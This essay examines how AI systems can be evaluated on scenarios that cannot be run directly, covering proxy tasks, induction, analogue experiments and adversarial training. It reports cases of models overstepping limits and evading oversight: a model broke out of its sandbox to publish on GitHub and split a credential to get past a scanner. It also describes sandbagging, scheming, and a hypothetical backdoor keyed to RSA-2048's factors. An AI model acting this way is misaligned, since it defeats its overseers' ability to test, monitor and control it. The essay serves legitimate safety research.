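# Testing AI Systems on Scenarios That Cannot Yet Be Run

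## What does it mean that a scenario cannot be run?

Developers test AI systems before release by giving them tasks and observing what they do. Some important situations cannot be tested this way, because the necessary material may not exist yet or the trial might hurt someone. Evaluators then test or calculate something else and use the result to draw conclusions about the original situation.

Suppose a company sells an AI model that reads engineering project descriptions and recommends next steps. The company wants to know how the model would respond if a customer gave it a working design for a machine that digs up rock and builds copies of itself. The model might warn the customer, refuse to help, or start improving the design. The company can't test this directly because nobody has built such a machine, and writing a working design would require inventing it. An employee could easily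 write a mock-up that leaves the difficult parts vague, but a capable model may notice that the design wouldn't work and treat the request as a harmless exercise. The company would then still not know how the model responds to a working design.

### Testing by sample

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. In most evaluations, someone chooses a sample of inputs, runs the model on each, grades the outputs and calculates a score. How well the score predicts the model's later behavior depends on how closely the sample resembles the inputs the model will receive then.

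There is a compact way to write this down in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which also starts from an engineering assistant, one that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. Let M be the model, x a project description and M(x) the assistant's suggestion. Let C be a detector that returns 1 if the suggestion would cause large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise. The company wants to know

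P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

where D is the input distribution: the range of inputs a system meets, with how often each occurs. An evaluator who could draw inputs from D, and enough of them, could estimate this probability by counting. In practice the test inputs come from somewhere else, usually from whatever the evaluator could collect or think up.

Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs used in testing and those met in use, and it can be large. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents engineering tasks with example cases and has them forecast how their work will score on hidden cases. Two of the tasks, one on faults in bearings and one on gaps in satellite images, call for models that work on new machines or in new regions. On these tasks the agents forecast scores of 75 to 82, allowing for a drop of only 15 to 18 points, and got 24 to 33. The researchers could measure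 the shortfall because they had the hidden cases, but nobody has such cases for the self-copying machine.

A single score also doesn't show how hard the test was. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to the high jump. A coach who knows only that an athlete cleared 85% of all attempts can say little about a jump at three metres, but a coach who knows that the athlete clears two metres and reliably fails above that can predict the failure. The prediction works because the heights the athlete has tried and the height nobody has set yet are on the same scale. It is much less obvious what scale would apply to a strange new machine.

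The target scenario is the situation that someone wants a conclusion about but in which nobody can test the system. A substitute is whatever evaluators test or calculate in its place. For the engineering assistant, the target scenario is the customer with the working design, and the mock-up is one possible substitute. Another is a proxy task, which evaluators can run and choose because they think success or failure on it predicts performance on the task they cannot run. For instance, they might give the assistant the design of a real machine that engineers invented after the assistant's training data ends.

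A substitute can show failures that the real system would not have, or miss ones that it would. Engineers who test autonomous systems often have a cheap simulator and enough money for a few trials of the real thing. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) proposes running some scenarios both ways and using the pairs to learn how to correct the simulator's results. This is a good remedy when the real system is expensive to test. The company has no such pairs for the self-copying machine, so it has to defend its substitute by argument.

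The argument concerns external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists criteria for it, including that test conditions should approximate realistic use. An evaluator can apply that criterion to a coding assistant by looking at how programmers work, but for a technology that nobody has built, somebody first has to guess what realistic use would be.

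### Why a scenario is out of reach

Some inputs take too much computation to produce. A tester who wanted to see how a model reacts to the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with no published factorisation, would have to factor the number first, even though the model might need only a second to respond. More money or a better algorithm could remove this kind of obstacle.

Other scenarios lie in the future. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) studies scheming, which means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The models in use at the time had little opportunity to do serious harm that way, so OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research built test environments that simulate later situations. They counted covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Training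 against such actions cut their rate in one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4% in the simulated environments. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise a test may have distorted this figure, and nobody could yet compare it with behaviour in the future situations being simulated.

How to test for a rare scenario depends on whether anyone knows what it would look like. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered nearly 200 million miles, and the company still cannot count on them meeting a tornado or an elephant (Waymo, 2026). But its engineers know what an elephant looks like, so they can type a request for one into the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates the matching camera and laser-sensor data, and see how the driving software responds. The Alignment Research Center considers a harder case, in which inputs that lead to catastrophe are so rare that billions of samples might not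 contain one. Nobody knows what such an input would look like, so testers cannot ask a simulator to generate it.

Asking the model what it would do does not help much either. A questionnaire asks a model to predict its behaviour in all the situations a question describes. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the severe cases may occur in only a few of those situations, which the model would hardly ever sample when making that prediction.

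Evaluators could stage other scenarios but should not. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems with bodies, notes that neither ethics nor the law permits systematic trials in which a robot may injure people. Simulators help only in part, because rare accidents often result from interactions between perception, control and contact that current simulators capture poorly. Research on biological weapons faces the same restrictions, so it uses proxy tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models while they attempted ordinary laboratory work for eight weeks, from handling a pipette to growing cells. No one made a weapon, so any conclusion about how much a model would help with a weapons project is an inference from those skills.

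Some situations can occur only once, unlike a dangerous trial, which someone willing to accept the harm could repeat. The usual example is the first real chance for AI systems to take permanent control from humans, after which there might be no one able to run a second test.

Finally, the system itself may not exist yet. In 2026, OpenAI had this problem with a model it had built to work on its own for long periods. The model had instructions to post a result only to the messaging service Slack, but it followed the conflicting instructions of a public benchmark instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment in which it worked) and published the result on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that existing evaluations had not captured failures of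 this sort. Further tests of earlier models would have done little to reveal them, because those models stopped and went back to the user when they met the limits of their sandbox.

Several of these reasons can apply to the same scenario. The design for the self-copying machine does not exist yet, would take an enormous effort to produce, and would be reckless to hand to an assistant of unknown character. Waiting would resolve the first two problems, but the company has to decide about the release now.

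### Missing inputs, ungradable outputs and unaffordable runs

People often confuse three different problems. One is that nobody can produce the input, as with the missing design. Another is that nobody can grade the output. Suppose a design turns up and the assistant returns four hundred pages of modifications, but no engineer in the company can tell whether they make the machine safer or more dangerous.

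Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have made nearly the same distinction. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler credits the researcher Paul Christiano with splitting alignment into two parts. The first is oversight, which is difficult when a human looks at an action but cannot tell whether it was good, and so cannot give a useful training signal. The second is avoiding catastrophes, because a system that gets perfect grades for every action anyone has seen may still do something disastrous on an input that never came up. The two parts need different solutions, since better grading does not help with inputs that nobody has, and finding unusual inputs is of little use if nobody can judge the system's answers.

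The remaining problem is money. Suppose the company claims its assistant could have invented the machine unaided, given a year on a very large data centre. A sceptic knows which experiment would settle the matter and could grade the result by building the machine, but cannot pay for the year of computing. Outside researchers routinely face a milder form of this problem. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, with growth of about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and conclude that independent replication is too expensive for most of those who would want to attempt it. The RSA-2048 case also involves unaffordable computation, but there the computation is needed to make the question, whereas here the system needs it to work out its answer.

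### Karnofsky's four problems

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, gives the best-known list of reasons why testing falls short. Karnofsky would like AI safety to resemble car safety. Manufacturers crash test cars, and the results predict real collisions fairly well. If they miss a fault, the worst outcome is usually a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky describes four problems that make AI safety harder to test than car safety.

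The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. A developer changes the training, finds fewer deceptive acts, and cannot tell whether the system has become more honest or better at avoiding detection. This is closer to the grading problem than to the problem of a scenario that cannot be run, because the developer has run the test and is unsure only what the result means. But it makes every substitute for such a scenario less trustworthy, because a system that behaves well for show can also do so in a simulation.

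In the King Lear problem, testers cannot run the scenario itself. Lear's daughters flatter him until he has given his kingdom away, and an AI system may likewise behave well only as long as humans can still correct it. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Inspectors can test a car on the road, but nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity to disempower humanity to see what happens.

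The lab mice problem is that the systems worth studying do not exist yet, so researchers are like doctors who may experiment only on mice. When Karnofsky wrote about the problem, AI systems showed little ability to deceive their supervisors, and he expected the problem to be temporary. It has partly gone away, because researchers can now study real evasion in existing systems. For example, when a scanner blocked the long-running model at OpenAI from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two fragments, reassembled them at the moment of use, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Researchers still cannot study the systems that will exist two years from now.

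The remaining problem, first contact, is the most extreme form of the lab mice problem. The future systems are far more capable than any human, and Karnofsky compares preparing for them to planning to meet extraterrestrials. A mouse shares most of its organs with a human patient, but it is hard to name a present system whose relation to a superhuman one is as well understood, so substitutes seem to me most doubtful here.

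### What developers and governments acknowledge

OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. It uses fixed sets of tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that act as auditors and keep altering tasks and surroundings until the model misbehaves. The auditors look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, that need conditions the existing tests lack, or that would be too consequential to risk in actual use. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Auditors widen the range of tests, but they have to construct each situation they try, so they cannot test a model on an input that nobody can construct. OpenAI has compared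 some of its tests with real use and found that they retain a useful signal, but it also warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They give three limitations of current testing. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the answer by a shortcut. Second, a model can score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. In one experiment, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, though their benchmark scores were nearly unchanged. Third, testers cannot foresee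 every way in which a system will fail.

Most of this gap concerns scenarios that somebody could have run. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests, for instance in the past tense. Any tester who thought of this could have tried it in a few seconds. Writing more tests, and more imaginative ones, closes that part of the gap. It does not help when measuring a dangerous ability might require prompting a model to take part in dangerous activities, such as steps in weapons development, which is another difficulty they raise. For such scenarios, the choice of substitute depends on why the scenario cannot be run.

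| Why nobody can run the scenario | Example | Available substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| The input takes too much computation to produce | The prime factors of RSA-2048 | A description of the input; a calculation from the model's internal structure; a proof that covers every input of the kind |
| The technology or event lies in the future | A working design for a self-copying machine | A comparable recent invention that the model has not seen; a simulated future setting |
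| The case is too rare to meet in testing | An elephant on the road; an unknown input that leads to catastrophe | Simulation, if someone can describe the case; otherwise a deliberate search for failures or a calculated probability |
| Staging it would be dangerous or unethical | A robot that may injure people; weapons work | Simulation; a harmless proxy task |
| The situation can occur only once | The first real chance for AI systems to take control | Repeatable versions with lower stakes; examination of the model's internal workings |
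| The system does not exist yet | A model two generations ahead | Smaller or earlier models; easier tasks; a present model with a deliberately implanted flaw |

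## What justifies a conclusion about an untested case?

Any argument from a substitute to its target scenario needs a premise that connects the two. The company that sells the engineering assistant could use any of five kinds of inference, which need different premises and fail in different ways.

### Five kinds of inference

A statistical inference assumes that the tested cases and the target cases come from the same distribution. Suppose the company draws a thousand project descriptions at random from last month's customers, and the assistant gives harmful advice on none of them. The company can then expect harmful advice to be rare next month, and can estimate how rare. The inference fails if the distribution shifts, or if the assistant recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. No customer described a working self-copying machine last month, so the thousand clean results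 are little evidence of how the assistant would respond to one.

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) describes a looser form of inference by similarity. Two systems are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has that feature too, or a similar one. The company might give the assistant the design of a dangerous machine that engineers invented last year, see it warn the customer, and expect it to warn about the self-copying machine as well. This assumes that the two designs are alike in whatever matters to the assistant's reply, and an overlooked difference could make the conclusion wrong. For example, last year's machine might endanger only its operator, and the assistant might warn only about that kind of danger. According to Crowther and colleagues, most philosophers of science think that an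 analogy can make a hypothesis worth investigating but cannot confirm it.

An inference by shared mechanism assumes that the same process produces the behaviour in the tested and untested cases. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside the assistant that represents danger, and show that this pattern causes the warnings. They could then expect a warning about any design that sets off the pattern, even one unlike those they tried. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the study of models' internal workings on the grounds that only an understanding of how a system works as a whole lets anyone anticipate its response to new situations. The inference fails if a different process produces the behaviour in the target scenario.

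Evaluators also argue from easier tasks to harder ones. If the assistant cannot design a working gearbox, the company may conclude that it cannot design a self-copying machine either. This assumes that a system that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one. Success with the gearbox would be very weak evidence that the assistant could design the machine. The inference from failure does not hold if the machine is not harder for the assistant to design, or if the assistant could have designed the gearbox but the testers failed to get it to do so.

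A deductive inference about an untested case does not require that case to resemble the tested ones. If a filter cuts every reply off after a thousand words, the reply to the working design will have at most a thousand words, whatever the design contains. In some cases a computer can check every step of such a proof. The conclusion can be false only if a premise is false, for example if the filter has a bug or the assistant can send files around it. But the conclusion may also be too weak to be useful, since a reply of a thousand words can still do harm.

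### Goodman's riddle

Four of these inferences are inductive because they go beyond the evidence. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a difficulty that affects all induction. Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald that someone digs up in 2040.

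Goodman argued that what counts as simple depends on one's language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. This was his answer to the most common reply to the grue hypothesis, that it is needlessly complicated. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2040 and to green things otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and bleen otherwise". To them, our word would contain an arbitrary date and theirs would not.

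The riddle applies to AI models. Any finite record of good behaviour fits the rule "behaves well", but it also fits "behaves well until condition C", for every C that has not yet occurred. C could be a date, a real opportunity to take control, or the arrival of a working design for a self-copying machine. A prediction about a scenario that nobody can run is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were the case. Goodman connected the riddle with counterfactuals, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) calls the two problems essentially equivalent.

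### Arvan's argument against safety testing

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, concludes that safety testing cannot work. Arvan argues that a language model can face a practically unlimited number of prompts and situations, so there is no practical limit to the rules it might have learned, and researchers see its behaviour in only a tiny fraction of those situations. For example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie from then on. No evidence from before that date could show which rule it had learned. That date has passed, but the same argument applies to rules with later dates. In Arvan's view, looking inside the model does not help, because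 researchers have to interpret its parts from finite observations too. Arvan also holds that infinitely more bad rules than good ones fit any record of behaviour, so a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

Part of this is correct, and probability theory shows which part. Let G be the rule "tells the truth" and B the rule "tells the truth until C", and suppose that C never occurs in testing. Both rules predict the same test results, so by Bayes' theorem

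P(G | results) / P(B | results) = P(G) / P(B).

No amount of testing changes the initial odds between the two rules, because tests can eliminate a bad rule only if the testers manage to create the conditions that trigger it.

But the same reasoning applies to bridges, medicines and bank clerks. A clerk who has been honest for twenty years may be following the rule "honest until the safe is left open on a Friday". The reasoning also applies to Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI systems as societies control people, through police, armies and social pressure. Any record of successful deterrence fits the rule "deterred until some condition C". An objection that rules out every inductive conclusion gives no special reason to distrust tests of AI. Unlike a bridge, however, a model may recognise an inspection, as Arvan also mentions. Researchers can look for evidence of this specific possibility.

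It is also a mistake to conclude that bad rules are more probable because there are more of them. Infinitely many rules can share a small probability. If the plain rule has a probability of 0.9 and the exceptions have 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, the exceptions add up to only 0.1. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* traces arguments of this type to the principle of indifference, the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. The same counting would show that neural networks always overfit (fit their training examples but fail on new ones), since a network can get new cases wrong in vastly more ways than it can get them right. In practice, networks often do well on new cases. Some defenders of counting arguments responded that they had never treated all rules as equally likely, and had weighed each by the length of its description. On that view, the question is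 which rules training favours.

Experiments suggest that neural networks favour simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes work in which researchers gave untrained networks random settings and checked which functions they computed on strings of zeros and ones. Simple functions appeared far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Since real data also tend to have simple descriptions, this bias would explain why trained networks do well on new cases. A rule with an arbitrary date attached takes longer to describe than the same rule without one, so it should be less likely to emerge from training.

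*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves a mathematical version of Goodman's point about language. For any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, a suitable description language can make any one of the hypotheses the shortest. A neural network's design and training determine what counts as simple for it, and researchers know only roughly what that is. "Tell the truth when someone can check" might be quite a short rule for a network, and it would earn more reward than plain honesty if graders reward lies that they fail to notice. The bias towards simplicity is therefore good evidence against a rule that changes on an arbitrary date, but much weaker evidence against a rule with a condition that training has rewarded.

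### The extrapolator's circle

To get past Goodman's riddle, evaluators need to know something about how the behaviour comes about. But it is hard to see how they could learn this about a case they cannot study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Researchers who want to know whether a substance causes cancer in humans test it on animals, because they may not test it on people. To justify extrapolating from animals to humans, they have to show that the two are alike in relevant ways. If showing this requires knowing how the substance affects humans, the animal tests were unnecessary. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, also describes the tempting shortcut of assuming that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they should not. That assumption would make extrapolation easiest to justify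 where people know least.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a mechanism that need comparing. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. To decide whether to expect humans to respond like rats or like mice, researchers followed the poison through the body. In the first phase of metabolism, all three species processed it in much the same way. In the second phase, mice made it harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison then attached itself to DNA in the liver and caused a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. They concluded, without experimentally exposing people to the poison, that the rat was the better model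 for humans.

The method works best at what Steel calls a bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence on the outcome has to pass. If the two species match there, earlier differences cannot have mattered, so researchers don't need to examine the earlier stages. The argument fails if any influence on the outcome can bypass the bottleneck.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the remaining question was what had caused it. Predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target population is harder. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used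 them for fishing. Statistics from the new region cannot show how people there would use the nets, because no one has one yet. Handing some out would show this, but then the study from the first region would no longer be needed. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, such as by trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region and asking people there what they would do with a net.

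Most target scenarios in AI testing are like the region without nets, since neither the input nor the model's response to it has ever occurred. The company could still examine the steps from a design to a warning separately. The assistant has to work out that the machine would function, recognise the danger and tell the customer. Testers can use recent inventions to check whether it recognises working machines, and familiar dangers to check whether it warns the customer. They would also have to show that its reply depends on nothing else. An assistant that also considered what it could do with such a machine itself might pass both tests and still help to build it. Asking the assistant what it would do, as Khosrowi would ask the villagers, is no more reliable than any other questionnaire about a model's future behaviour.

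### Fluids in place of black holes

Physicists have argued about a purer case, in which the target can never be tested directly. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit radiation, but the radiation from those astronomers can detect would be far too weak to pick out from the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid instead. If water drains away faster than sound can travel through it, sound from beyond a certain point cannot escape, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for sound in such a fluid can take the same form as those for light near a black hole, so the fluid should emit faint sound as a counterpart of Hawking's radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this in an extremely cold gas by measuring correlations between pairs of particles on either side of the point of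 no return, a measurement nobody could make on a black hole.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm that black holes radiate. On their account, the experimenters need an adequate model of the fluid, an adequate model of the black hole, and a match in mathematical form between the two. They also need a universality argument, which gives reasons to think that the effect does not depend on the system's microscopic makeup. Hawking's calculation relies on physics that probably fails at extremely short distances, just as the description of water as a continuous fluid fails at the scale of molecules. If the effect appears in water, cold gases and other materials whose microscopic structures differ, those structures seem not to matter, and they may not matter for black holes either.

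Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, express the argument in probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, universality has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each fluid has a 0.9 probability of showing the effect, and so do black holes. If it is false, these probabilities are all 0.3. Before any experiment, the chance that black holes radiate is 0.6. One fluid that shows the effect raises it to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.84, but no number of fluids can raise it above 0.9. Dardashti and colleagues prove that confirmation levels off in this way in general. They also find that physicists learn more about black holes from a fluid whose fundamental physics they are less sure of, which makes sense because people change their beliefs less when they already expected the result.

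Crowther and colleagues object to the argument's premise that the model of the black hole is adequate. They accept that experiments on fluids can show that anything which fits the model will radiate. But whether real black holes fit the model is an open question, and it was the reason for experimenting on fluids in the first place. They think that assuming the fit assumes the conclusion. In the invented example, the assumption is in the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 for black holes, which no observation of a black hole supports. Someone who instead puts the chance that black holes radiate at 0.6, whether or not universality holds, could still put it at 0.6 after seeing a hundred fluids emit sound.

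Others have looked for a middle position. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) accepts the fluid experiments as limited evidence, but finds that without implausibly strong assumptions they support only a weak generalisation from a few instances. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, summarises work arguing that the experiments can bear on black holes only if physicists either know that the small-scale physics is relevantly similar or can observe the large-scale behaviour of black holes. Neither condition is met at present.

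For AI testing, the criticism seems to me more useful than the proof, because it identifies where evidence is missing. Suppose a dozen models from different companies, built in different ways, all warn about every dangerous machine they are shown. This would be some evidence that the details of a model matter little, and so that the next model will do the same. A thirteenth model would add less than the second did. Evidence that the next model belongs with the first twelve could still change the conclusion, but testing more of today's models does not provide it. The engineering company is better placed than the physicists, though, because it owns the assistant and can examine its internal workings. The only part it cannot examine is the response to an input it does not have.

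### Harmless proxy tasks for dangerous abilities

For dangerous abilities that evaluators can study only through proxy tasks, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a framework for measuring "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. They want every study to compare people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Uplift is the ratio

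U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it).

If people score 20 points unaided and 50 with the model, U is 2.5. If they score zero unaided, U is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before.

Existing measurements of U vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, but data were released for only one. When Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, it found a U of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a statistically insignificant U of 1.15 on research tasks related to biological threats. In another study, with 15 teams planning attacks, U was 0.94, so the teams with a model did slightly worse. Most of these tasks ended in documents or answers, and a good plan is only a proxy for a weapon.

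To decide whether a proxy is good enough, the framework describes each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge it involves, the resources it takes and the risks it carries. A similarity index then compares the proxy's numbers with the target's, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the field. In the worked example, the proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that could serve as a weapon. Their similarity is 0.78, which a formula converts into a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid, meaning that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target well enough.

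The 0.88 is illustrative, because the researchers assumed the formula's parameters instead of estimating them from data. With the values they chose, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for "well enough" is also lenient. In the appendix, the researchers recommend a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. At 0.25, the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in the target. In the main text, they suggest a stricter standard, an R² above 0.25 on tasks outside the original sample, which would still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but it is a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

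The proxy in the example differs from its target mainly in risk. The two tasks differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, but never by more than 0.2 on the 14 features for thinking, knowledge and resources. A gap in risk is expected, because a proxy has to be harmless. But someone buying dangerous materials has to avoid attention, unlike someone ordering a harmless protein, and a model might be much more or much less helpful with that part of the task.

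Steel's circle appears in the procedure for checking proxies, which requires measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target. If researchers could safely measure uplift on the target, they would not need the proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking proxies against similar tasks that are safe to run, then extending the results to dangerous ones. This is reasonable, and it can test whether skill at growing some harmless cells predicts skill at growing others, but the step to the dangerous task is still an inference by similarity. They also call for theories of why a model's help improves performance, which could support a stronger argument. If a model helps mainly by supplying facts that people lack, researchers can ask whether a lack of facts is what holds back a would-be attacker.

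### Arguments from inability

A developer may also try to show that a model cannot do the dangerous task at all. The developer usually argues from an easier task to a harder one. Testers choose a task that is simpler than the dangerous one, or a step in it, and show that the model fails or that people do no better with the model's help. Meta, for instance, gave 62 staff volunteers a cybersecurity challenge and found no significant uplift from its model.

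The argument is much stronger if the task is a necessary step. Someone who cannot keep cells alive cannot grow a virus in them. If the task is only one that people find easier, the argument relies on models finding it easier too, and they often do not. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. It would have been wrong to infer from the miscounting that they would fail at the science. A model may also be able to avoid a step that looks necessary. For example, a model that cannot do long calculations reliably can write a program to do them.

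The failure also has to result from the model's own limits. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. A tester might ask a question once, get a poor answer and record a failure, while a determined user would give the same model a search engine, let it work for hours and correct it along the way. Vaccaro and colleagues list conditions that can increase uplift, including practice with the model, better tools, more computing time per answer and additional training on the subject. A test that omits these shows only that the model failed under the test's conditions. One evaluation they list had eight participants in each group, and a nonsignificant result from so few people is compatible with a large effect. They recommend studies with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern.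 Before claiming that a model adds nothing, researchers should also have to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

Better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the model is holding back. Some models deliberately do worse on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and extra tools or time would not reveal an ability that a model conceals well. Arguments that rely on a model's inability also stop working once models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

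## What can testers do about an input they cannot produce?

Testers can search for the inputs most likely to make a model misbehave rather than wait for a random sample to turn up a failure, though they can only find inputs that somebody is able to write. If engineers at the company suspect that the assistant gives dangerous advice about pressure vessels, they can write hundreds of slightly different project descriptions with pressure vessels in them and see where the advice goes wrong.

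### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses this kind of search to improve a model. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks for inputs that make the model behave badly. The developer trains the model to behave well on those inputs, and the adversary searches again. Once the adversary stops finding failures, the developer hopes that few are left.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed adversarial training for high-stakes uses, where a single action may be catastrophic. They tested it on a harmless stand-in, a system that continues stories and must never describe anyone getting hurt. A classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, had to catch every continuation that contained an injury. Contractors tried to fool the classifier with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced it and suggested replacements. Adversarial training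 increased the time they needed to get an injury past the classifier from about 13 minutes to about 26, but they could still do it.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano gave an example in which the adversary has no chance at all. RSA-2048, from a public factoring contest, is the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Suppose a model follows this procedure:

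1. Look through each input for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If the input does not contain them, behave well.
3. If it does, behave badly.

The check takes so little computation that the model could run it on every input. No tester can write an input that passes it, so no test shows the bad behaviour. Adversarial training leaves the rule in place because it corrects only the bad behaviour that the adversary has drawn out.

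Understanding the model does not help a tester produce the input either. A tester who could read the model's rule would know exactly which inputs trigger the failure, but would still have to factor RSA-2048 to write one. The example is an argument against any procedure that treats a model as safe until someone produces an input on which it fails. It is not an argument against studying how models work, because a sensible developer who knew the rule would scrap the model at once.

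The model might eventually encounter the factors after deployment. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) thinks someone will probably publish them at some point. They would then appear in news reports and search results, and every copy of the model might read them within a few days.

Nobody has published the prime factors of RSA-2048 yet. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The same day, Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that social media claims about broken RSA encryption were false, and traced two weeks of rumours to a discovery about a different kind of encryption.

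However, people have factored smaller numbers from the contest. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two records set in September 2026, the second by an Anthropic researcher who used the company's model Claude. That computation took about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 graphics processors for a year. By the tracker's estimate, RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years. This is a rough extrapolation that leaves out memory and other practical limits. A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 much faster, but the largest number the tracker lists as factored by the relevant quantum method is 21.

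An input that testers cannot produce may later become available, as the September factoring record shows. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of that number. A model that misbehaved only when given these factors would have passed every test in August, but since 19 September a tester has been able to expose it by copying the two numbers from a web page.

### Conditions that are easier to recognise than to bring about

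Hubinger generalises the example. Testers have a problem whenever it is easier to check whether an input meets a condition than to produce an input that does. Hubinger's main concern is a scheming model, which the post calls deceptive. Such a model would have a reason to look for such conditions, because it could use them to recognise when its behaviour could no longer be part of a test.

Inventing a self-copying machine might take decades, but a capable assistant could perhaps check a working design's calculations in an afternoon.

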